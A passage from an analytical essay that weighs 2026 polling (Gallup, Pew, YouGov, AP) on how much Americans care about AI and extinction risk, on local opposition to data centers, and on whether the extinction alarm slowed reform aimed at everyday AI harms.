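The share of Americans who named technology as the country's most important problem barely changed in 2026. Gallup asks about the most important problem every month without offering a list of answers. From January to July, less than 0.5% named advances in computers and technology in every month except April, when 1% did (Gallup, 2026). The share was 1% in each of the next two monthly polls. The January to July results match the figure of about half a percent that Narayanan and Kapoor cite. People could name more than one problem, and the July answers add up to 133%, so the low share wasn't caused by a limit of one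 answer per person.

Even that small increase may mean nothing. In a sample of 1,200, one extra respondent, six instead of five, can move the reported result from below 0.5% to 1%. The first of the two later polls would normally have been taken in August, before Coxon resigned. The category also includes every worry about technology, from superintelligence to a nearby data center.

The figure is much higher when pollsters give voters a list of issues. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reports that 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote. But voters could say this about as many of the 16 listed issues as they liked, and AI came 11th, just behind gun policy. The economy came first with 84%. According to NDTV's *US Midterms*, when Pew asked voters what they most wanted candidates to discuss, 29% named an economic concern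 and only 9% named the next most common subject, government ethics, so AI must have been below 9%. However, a September Emerson poll ranked AI regulation among the most important factors in people's votes, along with jobs, gas prices and the war with Iran, so the ranking depends partly on which issues a pollster includes.

Senior congressional staff had not expected AI to matter much to voters either. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a survey from before the summer's incidents, 6% of them put AI or data centers among the three issues that would matter most to voters, while 93% included the cost of living. If elites decide policy on issues voters care little about, as research cited earlier suggests, these staff members' own views of AI may matter more than the public's.

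The polls are evidence against any claim that extinction has taken over public life. Mollick could answer that he meant only that doom dominates whatever time people spend on AI, which a question about the country's biggest problem can't test. Opinion on data centers is better evidence, because it shows which part of the subject affects how people judge politicians. In the Pew survey, 61% of voters said they disliked leaders who support building data centers nearby, and 8% said they liked them. Even among supporters of Republican candidates, 44% disliked such leaders and 14% liked them. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) mentions another poll, in which 72% opposed an AI data center in their own community.

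Fear of extinction had evidently not displaced concern about noise and electricity bills. An Associated Press poll, published on the same day in September as the Politico results, also suggests this. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports that about two-thirds of Democrats in the AP poll were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, compared with about half in 2025. Neither poll provides much evidence about Mollick's own examples, jobs and schools, which don't involve a building site where neighbors can protest.

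The warnings may also have widened the partisan divide over AI, as single-issue campaigners had feared. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% recently among liberals, but went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. In Pew's survey, 54% of people supporting Democratic candidates called AI very important to their vote, compared with 34% of those supporting Republicans. Fear of extinction is still common on the right, but the gap makes it harder to find the Republican votes that a federal law would need while Trump is president.

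### Everyday reform in the same months

There is no obvious sign that the warnings of September crowded out work on everyday harms, or that any of this work stopped or slowed in the following weeks. The states' lawsuit against OpenAI and New Mexico's latest win against Meta both came in October, the Digital Fairness Act followed in November, and Europe's ban on AI systems for making sexual deepfakes began in December.

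The House was in recess, so it couldn't have dropped a bill on children's apps to debate superintelligence. On 15 September, Senator Bernie Sanders headlined a forum in Washington with Steve Bannon and attacked the power that a few very rich people have over AI. Critics of AI companies had been making that complaint for years, and the alarm about extinction gave it a bigger audience.

But this is a weak test, because courts and governments work slowly. The New Mexico case was in progress long before Coxon resigned, and the Commission had been preparing its proposal for years. If a state official read about extinction risk in September and decided not to open an investigation into hiring software, nobody outside the office would know. A fall in new cases might not appear until well into 2027.

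State legislatures will provide an earlier sign, since many begin new sessions in January, after their members have had all autumn to decide which AI bills to write. If they introduce fewer bills on hiring, chatbots and children's apps than in January 2026, and more on catastrophic risk, Mollick will have much better evidence than he had in November.
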